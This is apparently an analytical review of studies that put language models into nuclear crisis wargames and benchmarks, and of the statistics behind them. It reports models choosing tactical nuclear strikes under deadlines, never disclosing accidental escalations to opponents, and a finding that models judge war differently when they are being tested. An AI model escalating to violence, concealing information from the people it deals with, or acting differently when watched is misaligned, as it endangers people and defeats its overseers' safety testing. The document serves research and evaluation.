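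Random accidents also affected the count. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an action up to three rungs higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the affected player was told that the escalation was unintended. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model disclosed one to its opponent, although the program prompted the models to consider doing so.

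Both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars in the table were accidents. The model chose a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both to strategic nuclear war (1,000). Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war. The table counts each move at the level it reached after any accident, so some of the tactical nuclear use may also have been accidental.

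### The effect of deadlines

Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the crisis ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups:

| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, deadline | Mean action value, no deadline | Mean action value, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
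| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances with a deadline. On the last turn of a race for minerals, it weighed the danger of nuclear use against "certain strategic defeat" in its written reasoning, then chose a tactical strike and won. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint from it were badly wrong. A safety test without a deadline would have made the model look far more cautious than it was under a deadline.

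The games also differed in their scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts of power, while the deadline games included an expected first strike and a threat to the regime's survival. According to the first-strike prompt, success "requires decisive nuclear action", and according to the regime-survival prompt, "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

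The mineral race is the clearest evidence for a deadline effect, because its prompt does not mention nuclear weapons and GPT-5.2 still used them in both of its games. But the players were also told that the winner would take everything, which could also explain the result. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, though he does not say how many such rounds there were. Running every scenario both with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline has an effect.

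### What the rules rewarded

In Payne's game, the side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a lead of five points won outright. A cautious player facing an aggressive one would therefore lose territory every turn. Nuclear use wore down both sides' forces, but no victory condition rewarded a peaceful settlement.

Another rule gave players who planned larger threats a reason to use nuclear weapons early. Until one side had made a tactical nuclear strike, a threat against cities moved no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat. After that, it moved its full amount. Payne wanted the rule to preserve the difference between talking about nuclear weapons and using them. The models did not see the numbers, but they could see how the territory moved.

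These incentives may help explain why no model in Payne's study ever chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, in about 7 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may make capitulation hard for models to learn, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding was a losing move, and the prompts also warned that backing down would look weak or set off further challenges.

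The rules may also help to explain why nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down, since backing down in this game meant losing territory. The paper reports that opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions and 18 per cent of those at the tactical level or above, but a table in its appendix gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14 per cent, for the latter. Payne's blog post *Shall we play a game?* (2026) applies the 25 per cent figure to tactical use.

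GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games is more informative because it went against the incentives. The model kept choosing mild actions while it lost every game to the other two models. Payne attributes this to training on human ratings, which tends to reward harmless-sounding answers, but concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this explanation.

### Models that found a way out

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) described a game that began much more peacefully. Models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed neighbours with an old border dispute. They set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, they avoided war over several turns, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons to tilt the balance. The models again found ways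 out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations.

In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. They suggest that escalation in such games may come from the objectives designers set rather than from the models' dispositions. They contrast this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who argue that models escalate because their training text contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. Rivera and colleagues made a similar guess about training text in 2024.

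League and Dawson admit that they ran each version too few times to choose between these explanations. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the first two versions set no objective, and all the moves were free-form. They do not know which difference mattered. Comparing their second and third versions is a little more informative than comparing their game with Payne's, because Red's instructions changed while the moves stayed free-form. The change in results suggests that an objective can be enough to lead to nuclear use, even without a menu that lists it as an option. But models vary so much between runs that a few peaceful games followed by a few violent ones could still be chance.

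The two explanations are also compatible. An instruction to win might bring out habits of reasoning that a model learned from its training text. To measure the effects separately, researchers could run the same crisis with and without an objective, and with either a menu or free-form moves. Fifty runs of each of the four versions would take 200 games. If nuclear use rose with the objective under both kinds of move, that would be good evidence for League and Dawson's explanation. If it rose mainly with the menu, designers would have to consider whether listing a nuclear strike every turn makes it look like an ordinary choice.

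### One decision at a time

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark uses standalone scenarios instead of a game, which gives more control over what the model is asked. Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, collected 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. In each, a state faces a single decision, and no opponent responds. Seventy-six scenarios concern escalation, 25 arms control, 25 stopping another state's nuclear programme and 25 building nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommends one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

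The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by varying which country had to decide and which extra sentences the scenario included. Eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. The program shuffled the options each time because models can favour an answer for its position in a list.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of escalation answers. ERNIE had the lowest rate and GLM the highest. Both are Chinese, so the developer's country does not explain the gap. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did. Gemini chose both nuclear use (1.9 per cent) and no escalation (58 per cent) more often than any other model, which an average would not show.

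How readily a model escalated did not predict its answers on other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The models almost never favoured building nuclear weapons.

### Asking the same question again

All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. This is less erratic than it sounds, because even a model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would give it in all five runs only about 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). More worryingly, 24 per cent of prompts (42 per cent for DeepSeek) drew a nuclear recommendation in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an adviser who asked only once would not know which kind the next run would give.

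Free-form answers also vary. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) repeatedly gave five older models the same crisis prompt and found that their recommendations differed in meaning. They also found that, for most of the models, rewording the prompt could change the recommendations more than repeating it did.

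Changing the country being advised had a larger effect in the benchmark. In otherwise identical situations, models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent when advising Pakistan and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the benchmark has no correct answers to compare against, so it cannot show whether the differences reflect knowledge of doctrine or a stereotype about North Korea.

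Some prompts also warned that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions had a smaller effect, raising the rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. A version that mentioned a tactical strike instead had a significant effect only on DeepSeek. Because the warning about survival and the mention of a strike always appeared together, the test cannot show which of them changed the answers.

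Multiple choice may also force answers that a model would not otherwise give. To test this, the researchers took one prompt from each of 17 scenarios and added "None of the above", with room to propose an alternative. Models rejected the listed options in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects. Most of the 40 alternatives they proposed combined listed options or attached conditions. For 28 of them, at least one of two coders thought the closest listed option was the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force.

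This check supports the escalation results fairly well, although it covered only eight escalation prompts. It supports the arms-control results less well, because models rejected both options in 14 of 24 answers and in all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate about 70 per cent of the time in the main test, and some of those refusals may therefore have been conditional agreement, which the form did not offer as an option.

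### Two per cent and 95 per cent

Payne's 95 per cent is a share of whole games and the benchmark's figure of under 2 per cent is a share of single answers, so the two do not necessarily conflict. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of resulting in nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.98³²). To reach 95 per cent, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent.

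The difference in counting therefore explains a good part of the gap, but not all. The rest could come from Payne's scoring rules, the accidents in his games, his counting of some threats as use, or the effect of facing an opponent who keeps escalating. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In the benchmark, sentences about survival and a nuclear strike changed its rate of choosing nuclear options by about four points. In Payne's tournament, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one appearance in six without deadlines and in all eight with them. The benchmark never put a model in a losing position that worsened every turn, so it could not have revealed that behaviour.

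### Particular models under particular prompts

Each of these results is specific to a model version and a set of instructions. The language used can also matter. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Payne and the benchmark's researchers both worked only in English. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (3 December 2026) warns against treating the benchmark as a ranking of which models best suit nuclear decision support. Whether any model plays as a human leader would is a separate question.

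Newer models have also been released since these studies. Payne used Claude Sonnet 4 and the benchmark used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was available by November 2026. The only known test of this kind on models released since summer 2026 is an informal one on a personal blog, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026). Fitoussi asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. The strike was not explicitly nuclear.

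Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 21 when they came from a fictional country and in 27 when they were Chinese. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never when it played China against the United States. Fitoussi found a weaker version of the pattern in Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, and did not find it in the larger Opus 5.5. The evidence comes from one blogger's dilemma, with a few dozen runs per version, but it is a reason not to assume that results for one Claude model hold for others, or that results with invented countries hold for real ones.

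A government tool would differ further from the systems in these studies, because it would add its own instructions, documents and data feeds to the underlying model. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately. For a missile-warning assistant, testers would give the finished tool the same ambiguous radar track many times, with and without a deadline, and count how often its advice changed.

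## Whether language models can stand in for human players

Researchers put language models into crisis games for three purposes. Some want to learn how a model behaves, as in Payne's study and the nuclear benchmark. Others want a cheap replacement for human players, for example when no Russian general is available to play Russia. Still others want help with the work around a game, such as writing the scenario or sorting the transcripts. A model that suits one of these purposes may not suit another. Replacing people is the most disputed use because the model has to make roughly the same choices people would.

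### The same crisis played by experts and by models

In the most direct test, Lamparth and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the Hoover game about an AI ship defence near Taiwan, which 214 national security experts had played in 48 teams. The test is now mainly of historical interest because these models date from 2024 or before.

In each simulated game, a single model played the whole team. It received the briefing, the options and the backgrounds of six players modelled on the real participants. For each move, it wrote about 1,050 words of discussion among the six and chose the team's actions. The researchers ran ten simulated teams through all eight combinations of weapon accuracy, crew training and Chinese behaviour, for 80 games in each set-up.

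Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 16, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. China's behaviour affected the choices of the experts and all three models, while the weapon's accuracy affected none of them. Crew training affected only GPT-3.5's choices.

A "match" here means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is weaker than showing that the rates were the same. If half the human teams would choose an action and a model would choose it 60 per cent of the time, a comparison of 48 human games with 80 simulated ones would miss the difference about four times in five. Oddly, the least capable model matched the experts most often. The researchers' comparison of overall patterns used random answers as its baseline, and a model can easily resemble officials more closely than random answers do.

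The models were more aggressive than the experts in some respects and less aggressive in others. All three were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o used the AI weapon for automated targeting more often than the experts did, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. The number and aggressiveness of a model's actions also depended on whether it wrote out a team discussion first or simply named the actions.

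The president's instructions told players to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Unexpectedly, adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often and made the other two models less likely to hold fire unless fired upon. The models may have been following the instructions sensibly, since avoiding escalation came last. All the human teams received the instructions, so it is not known whether they affect people in the same way.

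The discussions were the least human part of the simulation. Lamparth and colleagues describe "farcical harmony" among the simulated players, and found that the players' backgrounds made no significant difference, even when they were described as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. This is a serious defect for nuclear research. In Schneider's cyber game, a cabinet overruled a head of government who wanted to launch. Six simulated officials who always agree cannot reproduce that argument, and running the simulation more times would produce much the same discussion.

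Newer models may do better. Lamparth and colleagues published their code and most of their data, so others can repeat the simulations with a current model and compare them with the same human results. They would need to rule out the possibility that the model is reproducing the experts' choices from published results in its training text instead of predicting them.

### A model as the adversary

A more modest use of a language model is to replace only the opponent. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The scenario, described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), was a crisis over a Russian drilling platform that anchored under naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The single game lasted five turns, which represented about a day. It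 shows whether experts find a model's play believable, though it was not a study of nuclear command.

The institute's prompt assigned weights to Russian priorities and institutions and penalised escalation. The model had to weigh these each turn and produce one national decision. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude, staged media footage and began deniable underwater operations. The attachés recognised this as the kind of pressure Russia applies short of open war. The model's moves also divided them over how to respond, as a good human opponent's might have.

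However, the players and outside specialists on Russia found the model too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, opened a personal back channel between leaders or reacted disproportionately. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no clear Russian aim. Some players also thought it kept up the pressure regardless of what NATO did. Wolfe attributes much of this to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not Vladimir Putin's habits.

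Payne's scoring rules rewarded escalation, and his models reached the tactical nuclear level in nearly every game. The institute's rules penalised escalation, and its model made no nuclear threats. The models and crises also differed, so the rules may not account for the whole difference. If the rules do explain the absence of nuclear threats, that absence is weak evidence about Russia. An organiser who wants to study how officers react to nuclear threats should decide when the threats occur, since how often a model makes them will depend partly on its instructions.

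Wolfe judges that the model created the kind of dilemmas a human team would have produced, but no group of attachés faced a Russia played by people for comparison. An earlier game at the same institute did compare humans with AI. In December 2023, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human security council and an AI one went through the same Taiwan crisis separately, while staff playing China responded to each. In a fair test of an AI adversary, several groups would face the model and several would face human specialists, and all moves would arrive in writing so that players could not tell which opponent they had. The organisers could then compare the players' decisions as well as how realistic they found the opponent.

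### The argument that games are about people

Some critics would object to replacing human players with language models even if players found the models convincing. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that the purpose of wargames is to draw out human judgement. With no nuclear war to study, researchers put people in a situation where their decisions have consequences. Those people bring institutional knowledge, risk tolerances shaped by their careers, and beliefs that might never surface in an interview. Much of a game's value is in showing how players reach a decision, such as which intelligence they discount or whether colleagues restrain them. Players can then explain how they decided in the debrief.

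A game between models produces none of this. Panda and Reddie therefore call it a "category error" to treat such games as wargames, as though the aim were to find the best move. In their view, the games provide evidence about language models but very little about a nuclear crisis between human leaders. Cohen (2026) adds in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that human players forget things, bear grudges against the facilitator and know much less than a model has read.

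These differences matter, but they do not by themselves prove that a model cannot predict what people will do. The main difficulty is that researchers cannot check a simulated president against real presidents in nuclear crises, whereas forecasters can check a weather model against the weather every day. Researchers can compare the simulation with human games, but the Hoover game offered no nuclear option, so even a perfect match there would leave the nuclear decision untested. To test that decision, they would first have to run human games that include a nuclear option, which are the games the model was supposed to replace. If the model matched the human players, researchers could then use it to explore small changes to the same scenario, though with less confidence the further they moved from the version people had played.

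### Why stand-ins may be too ready to escalate

Panda and Reddie attribute language models' escalation to the text used to train them. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats, commitment and resolve, while comparatively little has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments' public statements add to the imbalance. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing the threat, so states overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. The private meetings in which officials question those threats rarely appear in training data. An article from the Carnegie Council (2024) also mentions text-based role-playing games, from which a model could learn that players come for conflict.

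An older result fits this explanation. In the 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4-Base was by far the most violent model and the only one without later training on human feedback. But a single model is weak evidence, and League and Dawson's runs suggest that the objective in the prompt also matters. A clearer test would be to train two copies of a small model, one with much more writing on restraint and war termination, and run both through the same crises.

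Training text cannot be the whole explanation. Lamparth and colleagues cite Emery (2021) for the finding that early American attempts to replace human wargame players with computer models, long before language models existed, led to more "rational" play but also more nuclear use. Those early models were not trained on strategic writing, although their designers may have built in similar ideas.

Emery suspected that abstraction was the cause. Under this hypothesis, as summarised in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), highly abstract computer-assisted games hide the ethical and other non-material harms of war, so players do not feel how serious their decisions are. Abstraction could affect people too, and may partly explain why human players used nuclear weapons so often in SIGNAL. Researchers comparing a model with people should therefore give both the same amount of detail,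 or they may mistake an effect of the format for a difference between humans and machines.

According to Shrivastava and colleagues, Brewer and Blair argued as early as 1979 that computer simulations of crisis decisions could mislead policymakers because computers could not capture the real complexity of those decisions.

### Why model behaviour still matters

Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he replies that AI is already moving into military decision support and may later be used to select targets, assess escalation and handle crisis communication. If a president's advisers consult a model, its tendencies become part of how the state decides. It is then useful to know that a model becomes more aggressive near a deadline, even if no human leader would do the same.

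Panda and Reddie accept that games played by models can reveal how models behave, so the two sides disagree less than the phrase "category error" suggests. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI systems do not and never will hold the position that studies give them. That criticism is fair for games in which models act as heads of state, but it has much less force against a study that asks a model for a recommendation, which is closer to what an official would ask of it.

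Games with language models are also easy to repeat, which allows controls that human games cannot match. League and Dawson point out in War on the Rocks that human players bring biases from their backgrounds, that their physical and mental state varies from day to day, and that games push them towards action. Accounting for all this would take more games than even a well-funded programme could run. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* gave nine models an identical history of nine escalating rounds and asked each for a decision in the tenth, varying only the language. A bilingual official who played the crisis in English would remember it when playing again in Japanese.

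Repeating a simulation reduces only random error. With n independent runs, the random error in a model's estimated rate of nuclear use shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while any gap between the model and human leaders stays the same. Ten thousand runs can therefore give a precise estimate of the model's rate even if that rate is far from the human one.

| Claim | Games with models only | Games with people |
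|---|---|---|
| This model recommends escalation more often near a deadline | Can test it directly | Cannot test it |
| Leaders escalate more near a deadline | Can suggest it as a hypothesis | Can test it on the people who play |
| Officials follow bad advice from this model | Cannot test it | Can test it if players receive the model's actual advice |
| Models escalate because of their training text | Can test it with models trained on different text | Cannot test it |

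The chance that an AI adviser leads officials to a bad decision is the chance that it gives bad advice multiplied by the chance that they follow bad advice. Games played by models can estimate the first probability, and games played by people can estimate the second. If a model wrongly recommended escalation in 5 per cent of runs and officials followed such advice 40 per cent of the time, they would make a bad decision on its advice in 2 per cent of cases. Researchers could link the two kinds of game by collecting a model's answers to an ambiguous warning and giving the worst of them to human teams.

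### Helping to run and analyse games

A language model can help a wargame's organisers even if it does not reason as a president would. This appeals to armed forces because, as *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026) notes, they often depend on scarce wargaming expertise.

Panda and Reddie see uses for language models before, during and after a game. Beforehand, a model can draft the scenario and its updates, look for contradictions and prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask. These would keep facilitators from improvising different facts for different groups. During play, a model can help players think through the enemy's likely responses, or help the control team judge whether an unusual move is plausible. Afterwards, it can search hundreds of pages of notes for recurring patterns and for moments when players' stated reasons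 did not fit their decisions, and people would then interpret what it found.

Some of this help could spoil a study of AI in NC3. If every team uses a model to anticipate the enemy, even the teams meant to play without an AI adviser will have one. If Panda and Reddie are right about the training text, scenarios drafted by a model may offer plenty of ways to threaten and few ways to settle, so human designers would have to add more ways to settle. Analysis after the game is easier to check because two people can independently code a sample of the transcripts and compare their results with the model's. Cohen doubts that a model would reliably keep what participants say confidential, and officials who share that doubt may speak less freely.

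Adjudication needs the most care. *War Room*, the US Army War College's online journal, describes an exercise in which the faculty decided the outcome of large battles and a language model produced the damage assessments. The adjudicators also had the model compare the two sides' plans and recommend an outcome, without specifying any criteria. The model used the balance between risk and decisiveness, the integration of different military domains, and the handling of allies. These criteria broadly matched the curriculum, so they may have been adequate for a teaching game. In a research game, however, the model's criteria would help determine which strategies appear to work, and another version of the model might use different ones. Automation bias could also lead the staff to accept its rulings too readily.

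### A safety case before results reach policy

The safety case that Matlin demands would be required before a game using language models could inform planning, doctrine or crisis response, as well as policy. The five failure modes in his position paper might look like this in a game about nuclear command:

- **Decision laundering:** a planner who already favours an early strike cites simulated games as neutral support for it.
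- **Adjudication opacity:** nobody can reconstruct why the model ruled that an attack on a radar station had failed.
- **Role collapse:** the simulated defence minister, diplomat and intelligence chief all begin to reason alike.
- **Escalation-through-adjudication:** the model rules that an unclear radar track was a missile, and both sides respond.
- **Failure of strategic imagination:** the simulated leaders never think of a private concession that could have ended the crisis.

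Matlin argues that ordinary benchmarks cannot establish safety here, partly because a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. For now, Matlin recommends using open-ended games to stress-test models that might influence real decisions. Such a game can expose a dangerous model, but passing one does not show that a model is safe, partly because the model may respond differently when it is being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports this effect for judgements about war.

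This is a stricter standard than governments have usually applied to human games. The control team in the 1964 Sigma games also made debatable rulings, and senior officials took part without anything like a safety case. But there is good reason to hold a model to a higher standard. A human umpire who overrates missile defences distorts only the games that person runs, and another umpire may make the opposite mistake. A model with the same bias can skew all 500 games in one direction, and running 500 more would make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

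## What a small number of games can and cannot show

Researchers who study AI in nuclear command can draw four kinds of conclusion, from weakest to strongest: that an outcome is possible, that people reason in a certain way, that a condition changes behaviour, and that an outcome has a certain probability in the real world. A study design that supports a weaker conclusion may not support a stronger one.

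| Claim | Example | What it needs | Methods that can support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome is possible | A cabinet could hand launch authority to a machine | One believable case | Any game or exercise with human players; a workshop can only argue for it |
| People reason in a certain way | Leaders who doubt their own command links become more cautious | Recorded reasons from several groups, in games that differ | Repeated human games; workshops and tabletops can suggest it |
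| A condition changes behaviour | A cyber exploit makes nuclear use more likely | Random assignment, a comparison group and many repetitions | Experimental wargames for people, language-model games for models |
| An outcome has a certain probability in the world | One such crisis in ten would end in nuclear use | A record of similar real crises | None |

### From possible to probable

Playing a game once can be enough to show that an outcome is possible. In the cyber game, a team planned to protect its command system by "disabling to bring to an autonomous level". This shows that a group discussing the problem for an afternoon can arrive at a plan to automate.

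Not seeing an outcome is much weaker evidence than seeing one. If teams launch in 10 per cent of plays, an organiser needs 29 plays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one launch (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). If they launch in 1 per cent of plays, the organiser needs 299. The same limit applies to the stress tests that Matlin recommends. A model that never launches in 100 runs could still have a launch rate of about 3 per cent, and that figure applies only to the prompts tested.

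Claims about players' reasoning need evidence from several groups, because one persuasive player can supply a whole team's reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations published a comparison of six wargames. In five of them, players launched cyber attacks only after conventional weapons had done serious damage, and players repeatedly explained that they feared escalation. The games differed considerably, so the details of one scenario cannot explain this pattern.

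Even so, the pattern seen in six consistent games did not hold when the design changed, so it was not a general rule about crises. In the milder scenario of the later cyber game, Schneider and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it against the rival's NC3. Across all conditions, 40 per cent of teams launched cyber attacks on military targets and 30 per cent on civilian ones, although most still relied on diplomacy and sanctions. Perhaps a very good exploit outweighs the fear of escalation, or perhaps the two sets of players differed.

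Consistency across games means even less when the same language model plays every time. In Napoleonic games run by League and Dawson, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was probably reproducing the historical record, and France would have invaded in another hundred runs too.

Probability in the world is out of reach for all the methods, because it depends on which crises occur as well as on what leaders do in them:

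P(nuclear use) = Σₖ P(crisis k) × P(nuclear use | crisis k).

A game can give a rough idea of how likely nuclear use is once a crisis has begun, but only for one crisis and one set of players. The 9 per cent rate of nuclear use in the cyber game's second scenario applies to a country that a nuclear-armed neighbour has just invaded, and nobody knows how often that will happen. A team that worked on SIGNAL defends wargames in War on the Rocks as laboratories that produce large sets of human data where real-world evidence is scarce. The scarcity of evidence is a good reason to run games, but the rates of nuclear use in them are still not forecasts.

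### Five teams out of 24

The cyber game is the most thorough test so far of how a condition affects nuclear decisions, but some of its results rest on few teams. Of the 115 teams, 97 played the more violent second scenario. Only five exploit-only teams, or 21 per cent of that group, used nuclear weapons.

A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The intervals below use Wilson's formula, which works for small samples and for counts of zero.

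| Condition, scenario 2 | Teams that used nuclear weapons | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 5 of 24 | 9% to 40% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 3 of 26 | 4% to 29% |
| Vulnerability only | 0 of 23 | 0% to 14% |
| Neither | 0 of 24 | 0% to 14% |

These counts come from the published percentages and group sizes. They add up to eight teams, but the overall rate of 9 per cent fits nine.

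The overlap between the intervals for "exploit only" and "neither" does not settle whether the exploit mattered. Fisher's exact test is a more direct check. If the exploit had no effect, and five of these 48 teams were going to use nuclear weapons whichever handout they received, random assignment would put all five in the same group about 5 per cent of the time. That is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The figure would have been 11 per cent if one of the five had decided against using them, and it would be 2 per cent if the missing team belongs with the exploit-only group.

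When the conditions are combined, eight of the 50 teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, compared with none of the 47 without one. If the exploit made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.6 per cent of the time. Combining the conditions is fair because the researchers assigned the two handouts independently and one of their hypotheses was specifically about the exploit. The calculation treats every team as independent, but teams in the same session heard the same briefing and often shared a profession, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Even so, this is good evidence that the exploit made nuclear use more likely among these players in this game.

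The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between exploit-only teams and teams with neither handout runs from about 3 to 40 percentage points. There is also little evidence that a vulnerability restrained teams that had an exploit. The counts were five of 24 exploit-only teams and three of 26 teams with both handouts, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time.

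### Why so few studies have tests

League and Dawson complain that most of the self-described "analytic" wargames they have reviewed, meaning games designed like scientific experiments, lack adequate significance tests, enough control games or proper allowance for errors and biases. They do not list the games, so readers cannot check what share fell short. But even the cyber study, which had random assignment and a control group, reports its rates of nuclear use without uncertainty intervals or significance tests.

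League and Dawson mainly blame limited resources, and a sample-size calculation supports their explanation. Suppose an AI adviser raised the rate of nuclear use from 10 to 20 per cent, an alarming increase. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 200 teams with the adviser and 200 without. That is four times as many teams as played the cyber game's second scenario. With 24 teams in each group, they would miss the effect more than 80 per cent of the time.

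Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 24 teams in each group and no nuclear use in the control group, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level only if at least five teams in the other group launch. Any significant result will therefore show a gap of at least 21 percentage points, even if the real effect is half that. The direction of such a finding is more reliable than its size, and a non-significant result from a game this small is not evidence that a condition is harmless.

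### Twenty games out of 21

In Payne's tournament between language models, at least one side reached the tactical nuclear level in 20 of 21 games. The same formula gives an interval of 77 to 99 per cent, which looks precise for such a small study.

Only three models played these games, in six pairings, so the games are not the independent draws that interval requires. Claude Sonnet 4 played in 13 of them, so any tendency it has to escalate to tactical strikes could affect all 13 results.

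Twenty-one games is a reasonable sample for a claim about these three models under Payne's rules, but the sample is closer to three for a claim about language models in general. All three models reached the tactical level in some games, which gives an interval of 44 to 100 per cent for the share of all models that would do so. Even that range overstates the certainty, because the three are not a random sample of the models a government might use. The same result from ten unrelated models would raise the lower limit to 72 per cent, but unrelated models are hard to find because developers train on much of the same text.

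### Games, decisions and answers

The nuclear benchmark measures rates per answer, while Payne's tournament measures them per game, so the rates are not directly comparable. If decisions were independent, even a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use per decision would lead to nuclear use in nearly half of games of the length Payne used.

Independence is a poor assumption here, because a leader who has just used a nuclear weapon is probably more likely to use another, but some limits hold without it. Players made 658 decisions in the tournament, and 2 per cent of those is about 13. Those 13 decisions would put nuclear use in between 5 per cent of games, if they all fell in one game, and 62 per cent, if each fell in a different game. Nuclear use in 20 games requires at least 20 such decisions, or 3 per cent of the total. So however the decisions clustered, Payne's models reached the tactical level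 more often per decision than any model in the benchmark chose nuclear use. Some of the difference may come from accidents and from threats that his scale counts as use.

The length of the games matters for the same reason. Payne's games without deadlines averaged 21.6 turns, and those with deadlines 11.1. A player with a constant 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them in about 35 per cent of the longer games and 20 per cent of the shorter ones. But GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level far more often in the games with deadlines, so the number of opportunities does not explain the difference.

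Jensen and colleagues faced a similar problem in the benchmark. With nine possible states, three versions of the wording and five runs, one model can give 135 answers to a single escalation scenario. These answers share a plot, so they are not 135 separate pieces of evidence about how the model handles crises. The researchers therefore average the answers within each scenario before averaging across scenarios, and calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios.

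For a nuclear-option rate of 10 per cent, 135 independent answers to each of 76 scenarios would give a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. If all the answers to a scenario were the same, the study would have only 76 independent observations, and the margin would be nearly 7 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, and is larger the more closely the answers within a scenario agree.

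### The AI is the designer's assumption

In most studies with human players, the AI system exists only as the designer's description, so its accuracy is an assumption that better statistics cannot test. If a briefing card gives a warning tool an error rate of 5 per cent and the script then has it report a false attack, the organisers can learn what the players do after a false alarm, but not how often real tools raise them.

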